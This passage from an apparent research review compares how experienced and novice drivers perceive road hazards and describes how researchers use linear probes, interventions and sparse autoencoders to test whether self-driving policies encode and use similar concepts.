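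The two groups also said they would brake for about the same share of scenes, so experience seems to have made these drivers quicker to decide without changing what they considered dangerous. This seems to conflict with the junction result, but the tasks were different. Huestegge and colleagues used still pictures and measured when people looked at something already in the scene, such as children playing or brake lights, whereas the drivers watching the junction films were looking at an empty side road.

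### Predicting what happens next

In a hazard prediction test, the clip cuts to a black screen just as a hazard begins to develop, and the driver says what happens next or picks from several descriptions. The driver doesn't have to decide whether anything is dangerous. According to Raftery and Wundersitz, tests that cut to black can separate novices from experienced drivers, but tests that freeze the last frame have failed to, probably because the frozen picture gives everyone time to search for clues.

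Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting hazard perception testing to the Czech driving context*, built a test of this kind alongside a conventional one with button presses. They filmed about 17 hours of ordinary driving, found 79 hazardous scenes and shortlisted 37. Nine specialists in transport psychology and road safety then spent two days judging whether each scene was typical of Czech roads, gave enough information for a prediction, and cut off at the right moment. After a pilot, 18 clips remained for each test. In one, a lorry on a motorway is about to merge into the driver's lane, and the clip ends after the second flash of its indicator. Another ends just as a pedestrian crossing a dual carriageway emerges from behind oncoming cars.

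A driver who does well on such a test is good at reading the first signs of an event. This skill is narrower than recognising potential hazards, because every scene the Czech researchers picked contained a hazard that later materialised. Clip B could not have appeared in their test, because the question "what happens next?" has no correct answer when nothing happens.

Ventsislavova and her co-authors made a related distinction in an earlier paper on Israeli drivers, *An online hazard prediction test demonstrates differences in the ability to identify* (2022). Most prediction tests ask what will happen next, but Horswill, Hill and Jackson in 2020 asked Australian drivers to predict as many eventualities as possible, which comes closer to asking what might happen. Experienced drivers predicted more hazards than novices did. Drivers who reported no crash in the past two years also predicted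 more than drivers who reported one. Of the prediction tests described here, this open-ended version is the one best suited to clip B, because a driver can mention the child who might run out even if no child does. (A later section covers AI models that have taken hazard perception tests.)

### Visible and hidden hazards

Results from all five methods depend on the kind of hazard in the clip. Kahana-Levy, Shavitzky-Golkin and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of repetitive presentation of specific hazards on eye movements*, classify hazards by whether they have materialised or are still potential, and by whether the road user who might cause the collision is visible at the start.

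| | Road user visible | Road user hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Materialised | A cyclist on the pavement swerves into the car's path | A pedestrian steps out from behind parked cars |
| Unmaterialised | The cyclist stays on the pavement | Parked cars could hide a pedestrian, but nobody appears |

Clip A belongs at the top right and clip B at the bottom right. The rows are partly stages of a single event. Kahana-Levy and colleagues did not treat visible unmaterialised hazards as a separate type because every visible hazard in their films was on screen for some time before it materialised.

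In 2012, Crundall and colleagues instead classified hazards by the clue a driver can use to predict them. In a behavioural prediction hazard, the clue is the road user who becomes the hazard, such as a pedestrian walking along the pavement who turns towards the kerb. In an environmental prediction hazard, the clue is something else in the scene, such as a parked van that conceals a pedestrian. According to several studies summarised by Kahana-Levy and colleagues, young and experienced drivers identified hazards with similar accuracy when the clue was the road user, but experienced drivers anticipated the hazard much sooner when the clue was in the surroundings.

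Experienced and novice drivers differ on the clips with environmental clues, so a comparison that used only behavioural clues would reveal little about expertise. A policy could match experienced drivers on the behavioural clips and still do no better than a novice.

Hidden hazards also seem harder to learn. Kahana-Levy and colleagues repeatedly showed 23 novices the same hazardous clips, mixed in with other clips, without telling them what to look for. Over the repetitions the novices looked more and more at visible materialised hazards, but they didn't improve with hidden ones. More varied training may help. In *The effect of hazard perception training on traffic scene movies* (2010), novices trained by responding whenever they perceived a hazard in a wide range of films. Afterwards they were generally more aware of potential hazards than untrained novices. The two studies used different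 films and measures, so they don't establish that variety made the difference, but they suggest that drivers can learn to recognise this category without years on the road.

### Experience, crashes and test scores

Experienced drivers may share a grouping only out of habit, so researchers need evidence that it goes with better driving before they can call it a mark of skill. They have looked for this evidence mainly by comparing novices with experienced drivers and by following crash records.

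Most studies find that experienced drivers score better, whether the test measures speed or prediction, but the differences can be modest. In the Czech pilot study, which had 40 participants, the effect of experience was r = 0.21 for correct predictions and r = 0.14 for response speed, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of hazards they detected. Of the 31 clips, six showed a significant difference between the groups in the prediction test and three in the button-press test.

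Ventsislavova and colleagues then used these results, along with other criteria, to choose their final clips. In the main study of 225 drivers, the experienced group did better on both tests. Choosing clips that separate the groups makes such a result more likely, although the main study used new participants. The clips also over-represent scenes in which experience matters, so a policy's score on them is a poor estimate of how often it would agree with a driver on an ordinary journey.

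The evidence on crashes comes mostly from young drivers taking licensing tests. Raftery and Wundersitz consider a study by Boufous and colleagues the best guide because it used official records of both test attempts and crashes. Among 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales, those who had failed the hazard perception test at least twice were 1.83 times as likely to crash as those who passed first time (95 per cent confidence interval 1.27 to 2.63). Among men the risk was 2.5 times as high, and among women it was no higher. In Queensland, Horswill and colleagues found that each additional second of response time was associated with 21 per cent more self-reported crashes over the next year.

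The size of the benefit in Britain is less clear. Wells and colleagues compared drivers who qualified before and after the country introduced its test in the early 2000s. Two accounts of that study, both published in 2026, give different results. Raftery and Wundersitz report 3 per cent fewer crashes in the first year, counting only crashes that didn't involve low-speed manoeuvring and for which the driver accepted some blame. Ventsislavova and colleagues report a 17.4 per cent reduction. The discrepancy is large enough that neither figure should be quoted alone.

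Thomas and colleagues found no correlation between test scores and crashes reported to the police. However, *Visual motion sensitivity and driving performance and safety* (2026), a review, cites evidence linking slow responses on the test to crashes both before and after it, and to hard braking in everyday driving. Horswill and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a six-week online course in hazard perception. Trained drivers braked hard less often than untrained ones and spent less time speeding, which suggests that the skill itself affects how people drive.

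These results are all test scores, so they don't show whether drivers who sort scenes by surroundings crash less than drivers who sort by events. There are two reasons to treat grouping by surroundings as an expert category: it is associated with experience, and taxi drivers, who presumably spend the most time on the road, were the most sensitive to hidden hazards.

### Seeing a hazard and calling it one

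Several studies have failed to reproduce the difference between novices and experienced drivers, including ones in Norway, Singapore, Spain and Britain. Some of these failures have ordinary explanations. The Norwegian study compared 130 novices with only 28 experienced drivers. In the Singapore study, the hazards appeared abruptly, without the clues that experienced drivers normally use.

A more general explanation is that a button press depends on two things, whether the driver can tell dangerous scenes from safe ones and how willing the driver is to call a scene dangerous. Signal detection theory separates them. Let H be the share of hazardous clips on which a driver reports a hazard, and F the share of safe clips on which the driver does so. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then

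sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means that the driver distinguishes the two kinds of clip better, and a higher c means that the driver is more reluctant to report a hazard. Here are two invented drivers:

| Driver | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Relaxed | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | +0.5 |

The cautious driver catches far more of the hazards than the other driver, but both are equally good at telling hazardous clips from safe ones. A test with no safe clips would make the cautious driver look more skilled.

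In 2019 Ventsislavova and others gave drivers in Britain, Spain and China the same 30 clips, ten from each country. In the button-press test, British drivers were the fastest and Chinese drivers the slowest, and experience made no difference. Chinese drivers also rated all the clips as less hazardous than the other drivers did. In the prediction test, the national differences disappeared and experienced drivers outperformed novices in all three countries. Lim, Sheppard and Crundall had earlier found that Malaysian drivers also pressed later than British drivers, even though they looked at similar places. Drivers used to roads with many collisions may need to see more danger before they call a situation hazardous.

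The Israeli study measured the two components directly. It showed 26 clips from Tel Aviv, half of which contained clues to a real hazard, to 43 experienced drivers and 31 novices. Drivers first said whether there was a hazard and then chose what would happen next. Sensitivity and experience both predicted correct answers to the second question, but the criterion (how readily a driver called a scene dangerous) did not.

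Other results don't support the conclusion that prediction tests measure the skill and button presses add noise. In 2021, Crundall and colleagues gave British drivers both kinds of test, using the same computer-generated hazards. Both tests separated the groups, with a larger effect for response time. In the Czech study, drivers who had been in collisions were slower to press the button than collision-free drivers, but the two groups did not differ significantly at prediction. The two groups were uneven in size, so this result needs replicating. If it holds, safer drivers differ partly in how they respond to a hazard after seeing it, and a researcher who removed differences in criterion would also remove some of the safety-relevant behaviour.

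Clip B also shows that the formulas require someone to decide in advance which clips are hazardous. An experienced driver who worries about vans may report a hazard in clip B. That response is a false alarm if the label depends on whether a pedestrian appears, but a hit if it depends on whether one could be there. Huestegge and colleagues declined to use signal detection theory because what counts as a potential danger is partly a matter of opinion.

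### Choosing the people, the place and the evidence

Before collecting data, anyone comparing a policy with skilled drivers has to decide who counts as skilled. Driving has no equivalent of a chess rating, so most researchers use years of experience, but they disagree about how many are enough. Raftery and Wundersitz note that in the studies reviewed in *Road user hazard perception tests* (2019), novices had between 0.1 and 4.5 years of experience and experienced drivers had between 2 and 29, so someone with three years could belong to either group. Experience is also usually confounded with age. In the Czech button-press test, the experienced drivers averaged 40 years old and the novices 18, and 42 of the 59 novices were still at driving school.

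More experience doesn't always make drivers more sensitive to hidden hazards. Borowsky and Palacci (2019), in *The assessment of hazard awareness skills among light rail drivers*, showed 18 clips filmed from the cab to 28 tram drivers in Jerusalem and 26 car drivers. The tram drivers identified hazards better overall than the car drivers. But tram drivers who were still in training or had less than a year's experience were more likely than their experienced colleagues to respond to hidden hazards, and responded much sooner. Perhaps their training was fresh, or perhaps the experienced drivers had learned which hidden hazards rarely lead to anything. A researcher who used the most senior drivers as the standard would therefore have got a different answer from one who used the most recently trained. Selecting drivers by collision record as well as years of experience would reduce the risk of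 mistaking habituation for skill.

The choice of country affects both the clips and the drivers. Much of the sorting evidence comes from one research team in Israel, and drivers in Phoenix or Shanghai may not form the same groups. Researchers have long known that danger ratings differ between countries. Sivak and colleagues showed drivers in four countries the same 100 slides, half taken in the United States and half in Spain. Ventsislavova and colleagues cite Sivak's work as showing that Spanish drivers saw more risk than American drivers did, wherever the scene came from. The safest course is to use clips and drivers from the place where the policy will operate. If that is impossible, a prediction test is likely to work better across countries than a test based on button presses.

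Researchers must also decide whether to rely on what drivers say or on what they do. *Effects of Hazard Types on Hazard Perception and Decision-Making Among Adolescent Bicyclists* (2026) cites earlier work with a video prediction task in which drivers consistently scored higher for choosing what to do than for recognising the hazard. Drivers may slow beside a parked van without being able to explain why, and an interview would then miss a category that affects their driving. The right evidence depends on the claim about the policy. Sorting tasks supply the groupings needed to test whether a policy groups scenes as drivers do. But if the claim is that the policy uses a concept as drivers do, the researcher needs to know when drivers slow down or look towards the van. Sorting may be misleading here because severity matters much more in sorting than under time pressure.

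Finally, experienced drivers have to agree with one another to some extent, or there is no category to match. Test developers usually settle this with a small panel. The Czech researchers used nine specialists for their first selection and six for their last. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns* describes a test given to taxi drivers, for which one police officer and one safety expert evaluated the period in which a response would count. Developers also report internal consistency, which was 0.86 for the Czech button-press test and 0.82 for the prediction test (the maximum is 1). These figures mean that drivers who did well on some clips tended to do well on the others, but they don't measure whether drivers would group the clips the same way.

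For sorting, the share of drivers who put two clips together is a better guide. If 70 per cent of experienced drivers put clips A and B together, a policy that does the same will agree with 70 per cent of them, and no policy could do better on that pair. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. An even split could mean that each driver was guessing, or that half of them sorted by surroundings and half by severity. In the second case, an average over all the drivers would describe neither half, so the researcher should compare the policy with each half separately.

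## Testing whether a policy encodes and uses an expert concept

Once drivers' answers have established a category, such as "place where someone could step out unseen", a researcher can test whether a policy represents something similar. The researcher labels scenes with the concept, trains a linear probe to see whether the concept can be read from the policy's activations, and then intervenes to see whether the policy uses it.

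### Training a linear probe

Let h be the representation that one layer of the policy produces for a scene, and let y be 1 if the scene contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to y. The policy itself stays frozen, so the probe can't teach it the concept. The weights w also define a direction in the representation, because moving h along w raises p. If a concept has more than two values, the probe has a set of weights for each value and picks the one with the highest score.

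The choice of scenes matters more than the formula. Streets with parked vans differ from streets without them in many other ways, and a probe can pick up any of those differences. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, avoided this problem by using the driving simulator CARLA to make sets of images that were identical except for one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was present or whether a truck's left or right blinker was on. They made 500 images of each version at each distance, mostly from 5 to 50 metres, and tested the probes in simulated towns left out of training.

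The way activity is recorded can also hide a concept from a probe. A vision network produces a list of numbers for every patch of the image, and storing them all takes so much space that researchers often average them, which discards information about where things are. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged over the whole image, their probes of each model's vision component found almost no trace of which blinker was on. When they averaged the left and right sides separately, accuracy at 5 metres rose to about 85 per cent in one model and 73 per cent in another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Averaging could similarly obscure a concept such as "van that could hide a pedestrian", which depends on where the van stands relative to the kerb and the car's path.

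### Baselines and controls

A probe with thousands of weights may succeed by memorising. If the same streets appear in training and testing, for instance, it can learn which ones had vans. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task uses arbitrary labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising them. For road scenes, a researcher could toss a coin for each street, give every frame of that street the same label, and test the probe on new frames from the same streets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

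selectivity = accuracy on the concept − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a probe for vans is 92 per cent accurate. If it also predicts 88 per cent of labels assigned by coin toss, its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is only 4 points, and memorising could account for most of its accuracy. If it predicts only 55 per cent of those labels, its selectivity is 37 points and memorising explains little of its accuracy.

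Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more flexible probes low selectivity (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*), which is a good reason to keep the probe simple. However, a failed linear probe shows only that the concept is not linearly readable at that point in the network (*Excess Separability*, 2026).

A second baseline is a probe trained on the policy's raw input. If it does as well as the probe on the representation, the policy has not made the concept any easier to read. Some inputs make this baseline harder to beat than others. The behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning policies that Jeon and colleagues studied receive lists of vehicles and road points, so the raw input already contains much of what a position probe needs. A linear probe on camera pixels would do badly with almost any concept, so nearly any network would beat it. For a camera-based policy, a probe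 on a vision network that has never been trained to drive would be a fairer comparison.

Accuracy can also mislead when a concept is rare. If one scene in 50 contains a hazard, a probe that always predicts "no" is 98 per cent accurate. Many researchers therefore report the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right and R is the share of real cases it detects. The always-"no" probe detects no hazards, so its F1 score is 0.

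Even a probe that passes these checks may have learned an easier, related concept. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) wanted a probe to detect stopped vehicles blocking the lane, but in one of their simulators it was better at distinguishing vehicles from empty road than stopped vehicles from moving ones.

### What policies encode about other vehicles

Jeon and colleagues applied linear probes to three kinds of driving model. They trained a behaviour cloning policy on up to 80,000 scenes from Waymo's recorded drives and a reinforcement learning policy on up to 10,000. The third model, SMART, learns by imitation to predict the movements of up to 32 vehicles at once. They divided the area around the car into 64 square cells, each 12.5 metres across. They then trained some probes to identify the cell that the car would occupy one, two, three or four seconds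 later, and others to do the same for the vehicles around it.

The behaviour cloning policy's own future position was fairly easy to read from its representation, with an F1 score above 50 per cent. For surrounding vehicles, the score stayed below 10 per cent, though it was higher than from raw input. The table shows this gain over raw input in F1 points.

| Policy | Training scenes | 1 second ahead | 4 seconds ahead |
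|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 10,000 | +7.0 | +1.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 80,000 | +6.1 | +1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | +4.9 | +5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | +5.6 | −0.8 |

For behaviour cloning, the gains stopped at about 10,000 training scenes. An earlier workshop paper by Jeon, Kim and colleagues, *Interpreting the Planning and Reasoning Ability of Imitation Learning in Autonomous Driving*, used no more scenes than that and reported a steady rise. The policy's driving also stopped improving. In new scenes, its rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 18.3 per cent with 100 training scenes to 7.3 per cent with 10,000, and was still 7.3 per cent with 80,000.

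With more training, the reinforcement learning policy's collision rate fell from 9.1 to 2.3 per cent, but its representation lost its advantage over the raw input for predicting what other vehicles would do four seconds ahead. A policy can therefore learn to drive much more safely without its representation making the more distant future of other vehicles easier to predict. SMART kept its advantage at longer range, as one might expect of a model trained to predict whole trajectories.

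With more data, the representations of the behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning policies also became more informative about vehicles that would soon be close to the car than about distant ones. But among nearby vehicles, they were not clearly more informative about those approaching than about those moving away, the distinction that matters most for a hazard.

Jeon and colleagues then removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes. With all the other vehicles gone, the policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving on an empty road should be easier. The effect shrank as the training data grew. The researchers conclude that the policies relied partly, and spuriously, on the presence of traffic. However, empty roads are rare in the recordings, so the policies may have been worse in any unfamiliar scene.

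The researchers compared the probe's output for each cell before a crash with that cell's average over whole runs. For the behaviour cloning policy, the signal around the vehicle it was about to hit stayed weak and diffuse until the last 10 time steps, or one second, before the collision. A car at 30 mph travels about 13 metres in one second, roughly its stopping distance under hard braking. The reinforcement learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely to provide much evidence. All these runs ended in a collision, so they don't show how early the signal appeared when a policy avoided one. The probe also reads other vehicles' positions poorly, so it could have missed an earlier signal.

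### Absent concepts and unused concepts

When a system gets something wrong, a probe can help to show whether the information was missing or merely unused. Theodoridis and colleagues made this comparison in six small vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. The models were small enough to run on a car's computer, and one of them, DriveFusionQA, had extra training on driving. Answering questions isn't driving, but it gives an output to compare with the probe. These are some of the results at the shortest distance, where guessing would score 50 per cent:

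| Question | Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | Qwen3-VL | 100% | 99.9% |
| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | InternVL3.5 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Which side of the road is the pedestrian on? | DriveFusionQA | 63% | 99.0% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | InternVL3.5 | 53% | 63.0% |

A linear probe could read the blinker almost perfectly from InternVL3.5's last layer, but the model still answered at chance. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. They call it a perceptual failure when a linear probe can't read the information from the last layer. Only a linear step separates that layer from the answer, so they argue that the model can't use information the probe can't find there. The pedestrian's direction was a perceptual failure, with all six models answering at about chance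 and the probes reaching only 61 to 67 per cent. This matters for predicting hazards because a pedestrian turning towards the kerb is one of the clues drivers use.

Probes detected a pedestrian almost perfectly up to 20 metres away, but less well from 30 to 50 metres. From 20 metres on, the vision components retained almost nothing about which blinker was on or which way a bicycle was facing.

Some of the cognitive failures may come from having to answer in words. The models had to give their highest score to one exact word, and similar words could take some of the probability. In several cases, a classifier that used the scores of a few related words closed most of the gap, but in others it didn't help. A policy that outputs steering and braking would not have this problem.

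A policy can encode a concept that a probe can detect but that barely affects what the policy does. Cercola and colleagues studied Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that takes images from four cameras and the car's recent motion, writes out some reasoning and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. They built pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane. A linear probe distinguished the two with an area under the curve of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet 58.1 per cent of the planned paths ran into the obstacle's space, and the model planned such paths in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead.

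At 8 metres from the obstacle, the policy planned to brake nearly to a stop in most cases, but this was too late. The obstacle had too little influence on the plans compared with the car's own recent motion. Removing the motion history changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. This resembles the copycat problem, in which a cloned policy continues whatever the car was already doing.

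A researcher can also test for use without a probe, by changing the scene and comparing the plans. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited pedestrians out of real camera frames and gave both versions to six driving policies, including Alpamayo-1.5. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of where the pedestrian was going to be. With the pedestrian visible, the plan clearly changed to avoid them in only 15 of these cases (1.9 per cent). In a related test, making the picture look like night changed every policy's average plan more than removing the pedestrian did. These were single plans, and a policy that replans as it approaches might do better. Some of the policies were also tested in conditions far from those they were trained on.

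Editing the scene shows whether a policy responds to a pedestrian, but not which internal feature is responsible.

### Intervening along the probe's direction

To test a particular feature, researchers change the representation and let the rest of the network run as usual. The simplest intervention is

h′ = h + αw,

where w is the probe's direction and α sets the size of the push. A positive α adds the concept and a negative one takes it away. If α is too small, nothing happens. If it is too large, the network receives activity unlike anything it normally produces, and its output may change for reasons unrelated to the concept. Researchers therefore need to try several strengths and compare the results with equally large pushes in random directions. When removing a concept has no effect, the policy may still be using another copy of the information elsewhere.

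Theodoridis and colleagues used such pushes to change how their models described an image. Pushing towards "no pedestrian" removed the pedestrian from the description, and left the rest accurate, in 94 to 100 per cent of usable cases. This measure is generous because a case counted as a success if any of five strengths worked. They also did not compare the results with pushes in random directions. In DriveFusionQA, a probe could predict the number of pedestrians with 82 per cent accuracy, but pushing along its direction changed the description in only 3 of 38 cases. By contrast, a push in InternVL3.5 changed which blinker the model described as lit in 26 of 31 cases, even though the model had answered the direct question at chance. The two tasks used different prompts, but the result suggests that a direction can change the output when pushed without determining the answer in ordinary use.

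Jeon and colleagues made a similar change to one surrounding vehicle at a time. Let g_o be the 128 numbers that represent vehicle o in an early layer, S the set of future times, and w_l^s the probe's direction for placing the vehicle in grid cell l at time s. The altered numbers are

g′_o = g_o + (α/|S|) Σ_s w_l^s.

This pushes the vehicle's representation towards the chosen future positions. The rest of the network, f, then computes later activity h′ = f(g′) from the altered early layer g′, and a second probe, e, decodes the car's own plan from that activity as p′ = e(h′).

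In some cases, the researchers moved the other vehicle's predicted path into the car's way to see whether the car's plan would change to avoid it. In others, they corrected a wrong prediction to see whether the plan improved. The table shows how often the decoded plan changed as intended.

| Model | Conflict created | Prediction corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
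| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The behaviour cloning policy's plan changed route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for it, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 that called for more speed.

These results are evidence that the features the probe found for other vehicles can affect the later activity that contains the car's plan. They don't show that the car would have driven differently, because the effect was measured with a second probe rather than from the altered policies' steering or speed. Jeon and colleagues also show only a few examples with random labels, some of which left the plan unchanged while another made it zigzag. Without a success rate for random labels, we can't tell how much of the 61 to 64 per cent depended on the content of the prediction.

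Cercola and colleagues did measure driving, but they adjusted the path instead of the representation. While Alpamayo-1.5 was generating a path, they penalised it for going past a safe stopping point. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that ran into its space fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent. In 24 simulated encounters that required braking for a stopped car, collisions fell from 13 to none. The model could therefore brake correctly when the penalty guided it. The experiment doesn't identify a feature that the policy normally uses to brake, which would require changing the representation and then measuring the driving.

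### Probing for a potential hazard

The four clips show how easily a probe for an expert category could go wrong. Suppose a researcher labels clips A and B (the street with the parked van) as containing a potential hazard, and clips C and D (the motorway) as not containing one. A probe that detected only streets would classify all four correctly, as would one that detected only vans. Adding a thousand more clips of each kind wouldn't help if all the streets had vans and none of the motorways did.

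Matched clips separate these possibilities by changing one thing at a time.

| Clip | Could someone emerge unseen? | Is it a street? | Is there a van? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B with the van removed | No | Yes | No |
| B with the van flush against a long wall | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | No | No |
| D with a broken-down van on the hard shoulder | Yes | No | Yes |
| Country lane with a concealed driveway | Yes | No | No |

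A probe that detects streets now gets two of the six right, one that detects vans gets four, and only one that tracks hidden places gets all six. A real test would need many versions of each clip, with all clips from some locations held back for testing. The researcher could also train the probe on vans alone and test it on driveways. If it failed there, the policy might represent vans that block the view without having the broader category that experienced drivers use.

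Experienced drivers should supply the labels, for example by listing everything that might happen next. If 70 per cent mention a person stepping out, the researcher can train the probe to predict 0.7 instead of "yes". Until the pedestrian appears, clip A is like clip B and needs the same label. Once the pedestrian appears, clip A also contains a materialised hazard, so the researcher should leave those later frames out of training. Clip C is a useful check, because a probe that outputs a potential hazard when the car ahead brakes is responding to danger in general.

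Before intervening, the researcher can compare the policy's speed with and without the van, in a place where experienced drivers slow down. If the policy passes at 28 mph in both cases, it isn't using the concept to choose its speed, even if the probe detects the concept. If it passes at 22 mph with the van and 28 mph without it, the researcher can subtract the probe's direction from the policy's activations in clip B. If the speed then rises to about 27 mph, while random changes of the same size leave it near 22, the policy probably uses that feature to slow down. Adding the direction to the clip without the van should have the opposite effect. The researcher should also repeat the intervention with the direction of a probe for vans in general, since the policy might slow for every van, including the one against the wall.

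### What researchers have probed for so far

The probes described here test for positions, visible objects and obstacles in the lane. These categories are necessary for driving, but they don't distinguish experienced drivers from novices.

Newer work by Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, comes closer. They trained linear probes on three driving policies to predict a collision, a traffic violation or a departure from the route within the next two seconds. When a moment before a failure was paired with an ordinary one, the probes rated the first as riskier 83 to 87 per cent of the time. But the labels came from the policies' own failures, so clip B would count as safe if the car got past the van without incident.

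*OnCue* (2026) tests how a planner handles hidden hazards by having pedestrians emerge from places the planner can't see, but it measures driving, not representations. In 16 of its tests, a simple rule-based planner hit the pedestrian 87.5 per cent of the time when its view was blocked and about 31 per cent of the time when it could see everything. LatentDriver, a learned planner, hit the pedestrian half the time in both conditions, so the blocked view can't explain its failures.

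Neither study takes its labels from experienced drivers. Even with such labels, a probe could only test for categories that someone had already labeled. Finding others requires methods such as sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a representation without labels.

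## Interpreting features the policy learned without labels

If a policy groups roads by how much glare is on them, a researcher can find this with a probe only after labeling scenes for glare. A sparse autoencoder might reveal the grouping without labels, but the researcher then has to work out what each extracted feature responds to.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more features than units, so it gives each feature its own direction across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover those directions. If h is the policy's representation of a scene, then

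z = TopK(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz.

The first line is the encoder, which computes an activation for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the representation as ĥ. Each column of D is the direction for one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the reconstruction loss, while the policy stays frozen. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes another common design, in which a penalty on the activations replaces the fixed k.

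Without a limit on active features, the autoencoder could spread every scene across the whole dictionary. With a limit of three (k = 3), it might reconstruct clip A (the pedestrian stepping out) from features for a residential street, a parked van and a pedestrian. But the loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, so the features need not match human concepts.

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied the method to two driving models, GTRS and iPad, which score many candidate paths and choose the best. They trained autoencoders on the layer just before the scoring stage, then tested how well GTRS drove when that stage received ĥ instead of h. The driving score combines progress with penalties for errors such as collisions and leaving the road. GTRS scored 0.524 without an autoencoder.

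| Features in dictionary | Active at once | Variance explained | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The dictionary of 128 features explained more variance than the dictionary of 64, but the model drove worse with its reconstructions. Motzkus and Bernhard chose 256 features because that size best isolated the car's speed, acceleration and route command in individual features. Larger dictionaries spread this information over several features and were more likely to memorise particular recordings.

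Each GTRS decision is still a mixture of 64 active features, a quarter of the chosen dictionary, which makes it harder to tell what any one of them contributes. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives under 1 per cent of the dictionary as the typical active share for language models.

### Naming a feature

The first step in naming a feature is to look at the scenes that activate it most. Motzkus and Bernhard also ranked scenes by attribution, an estimate of how much the feature contributed to the chosen path's score. The two rankings can differ. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but had a negative attribution for the chosen path, which went straight on.

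Next, they clustered features that tended to be active in the same scenes. One cluster responded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other traffic, and a third to straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

The third step traces a feature's contribution back to the camera image, producing a heatmap of the pixels that mattered. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that these maps can be misleading. A feature for weather or lighting has no particular location, and some features respond to everything except a certain object. A feature may also depend on the car's speed instead of the image. In GTRS, the design of the image network tended to concentrate attribution in the centre of the picture, which could hide the real signal.

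A researcher can remove an input and see which features change. Removing the iPad's rear camera changed none of them, so the model doesn't seem to use that camera.

Editing one object in the image is a more precise test. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) did this with a planner that uses one front camera, keeping the route command and the car's past motion fixed. In one example, changing green lights to red strongly affected a few features and changed the plan from driving on to stopping. The researchers then amplified individual features to see whether the car would brake. Across red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, the effect on braking had the expected sign in 61 per cent of cases. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounted for only about 3 per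 cent of the variation in the braking effect. A feature could therefore be named "red light" because of what activates it and still have little effect on stopping.

Gagvani and colleagues also found four clusters of features, which identified the route command (left, right or straight) with 98.3 per cent accuracy. Two of the clusters separated slow from fast driving on straight routes. But the planner receives the route command and the car's past motion as inputs. When the researchers combined those inputs with different images, only about a third of the variation in the features depended on the image at all. That share would change with the range of inputs, but the clusters mainly reflect what the car is doing. They wouldn't separate clip B, where a van could be hiding someone, from an equally slow drive down a safe street.

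### A "car ahead" feature and the traffic-light score

GTRS produces separate scores for progress, collisions, traffic-light compliance and other aspects of driving. To connect features to these scores, Motzkus and Bernhard replaced a feature's activation with its average and measured how each score changed. The features for a car ahead influenced every score. Their influence on the collision scores was much stronger for candidate paths that would hit that car, as it should be.

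One of these features, number 58, also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, since a car close ahead often means there is a junction or a traffic light. Human drivers presumably use this clue too, for example when a lorry blocks their view of the lights. Relying on the car ahead would be a fault when the light is visible, because that car might run a red light.

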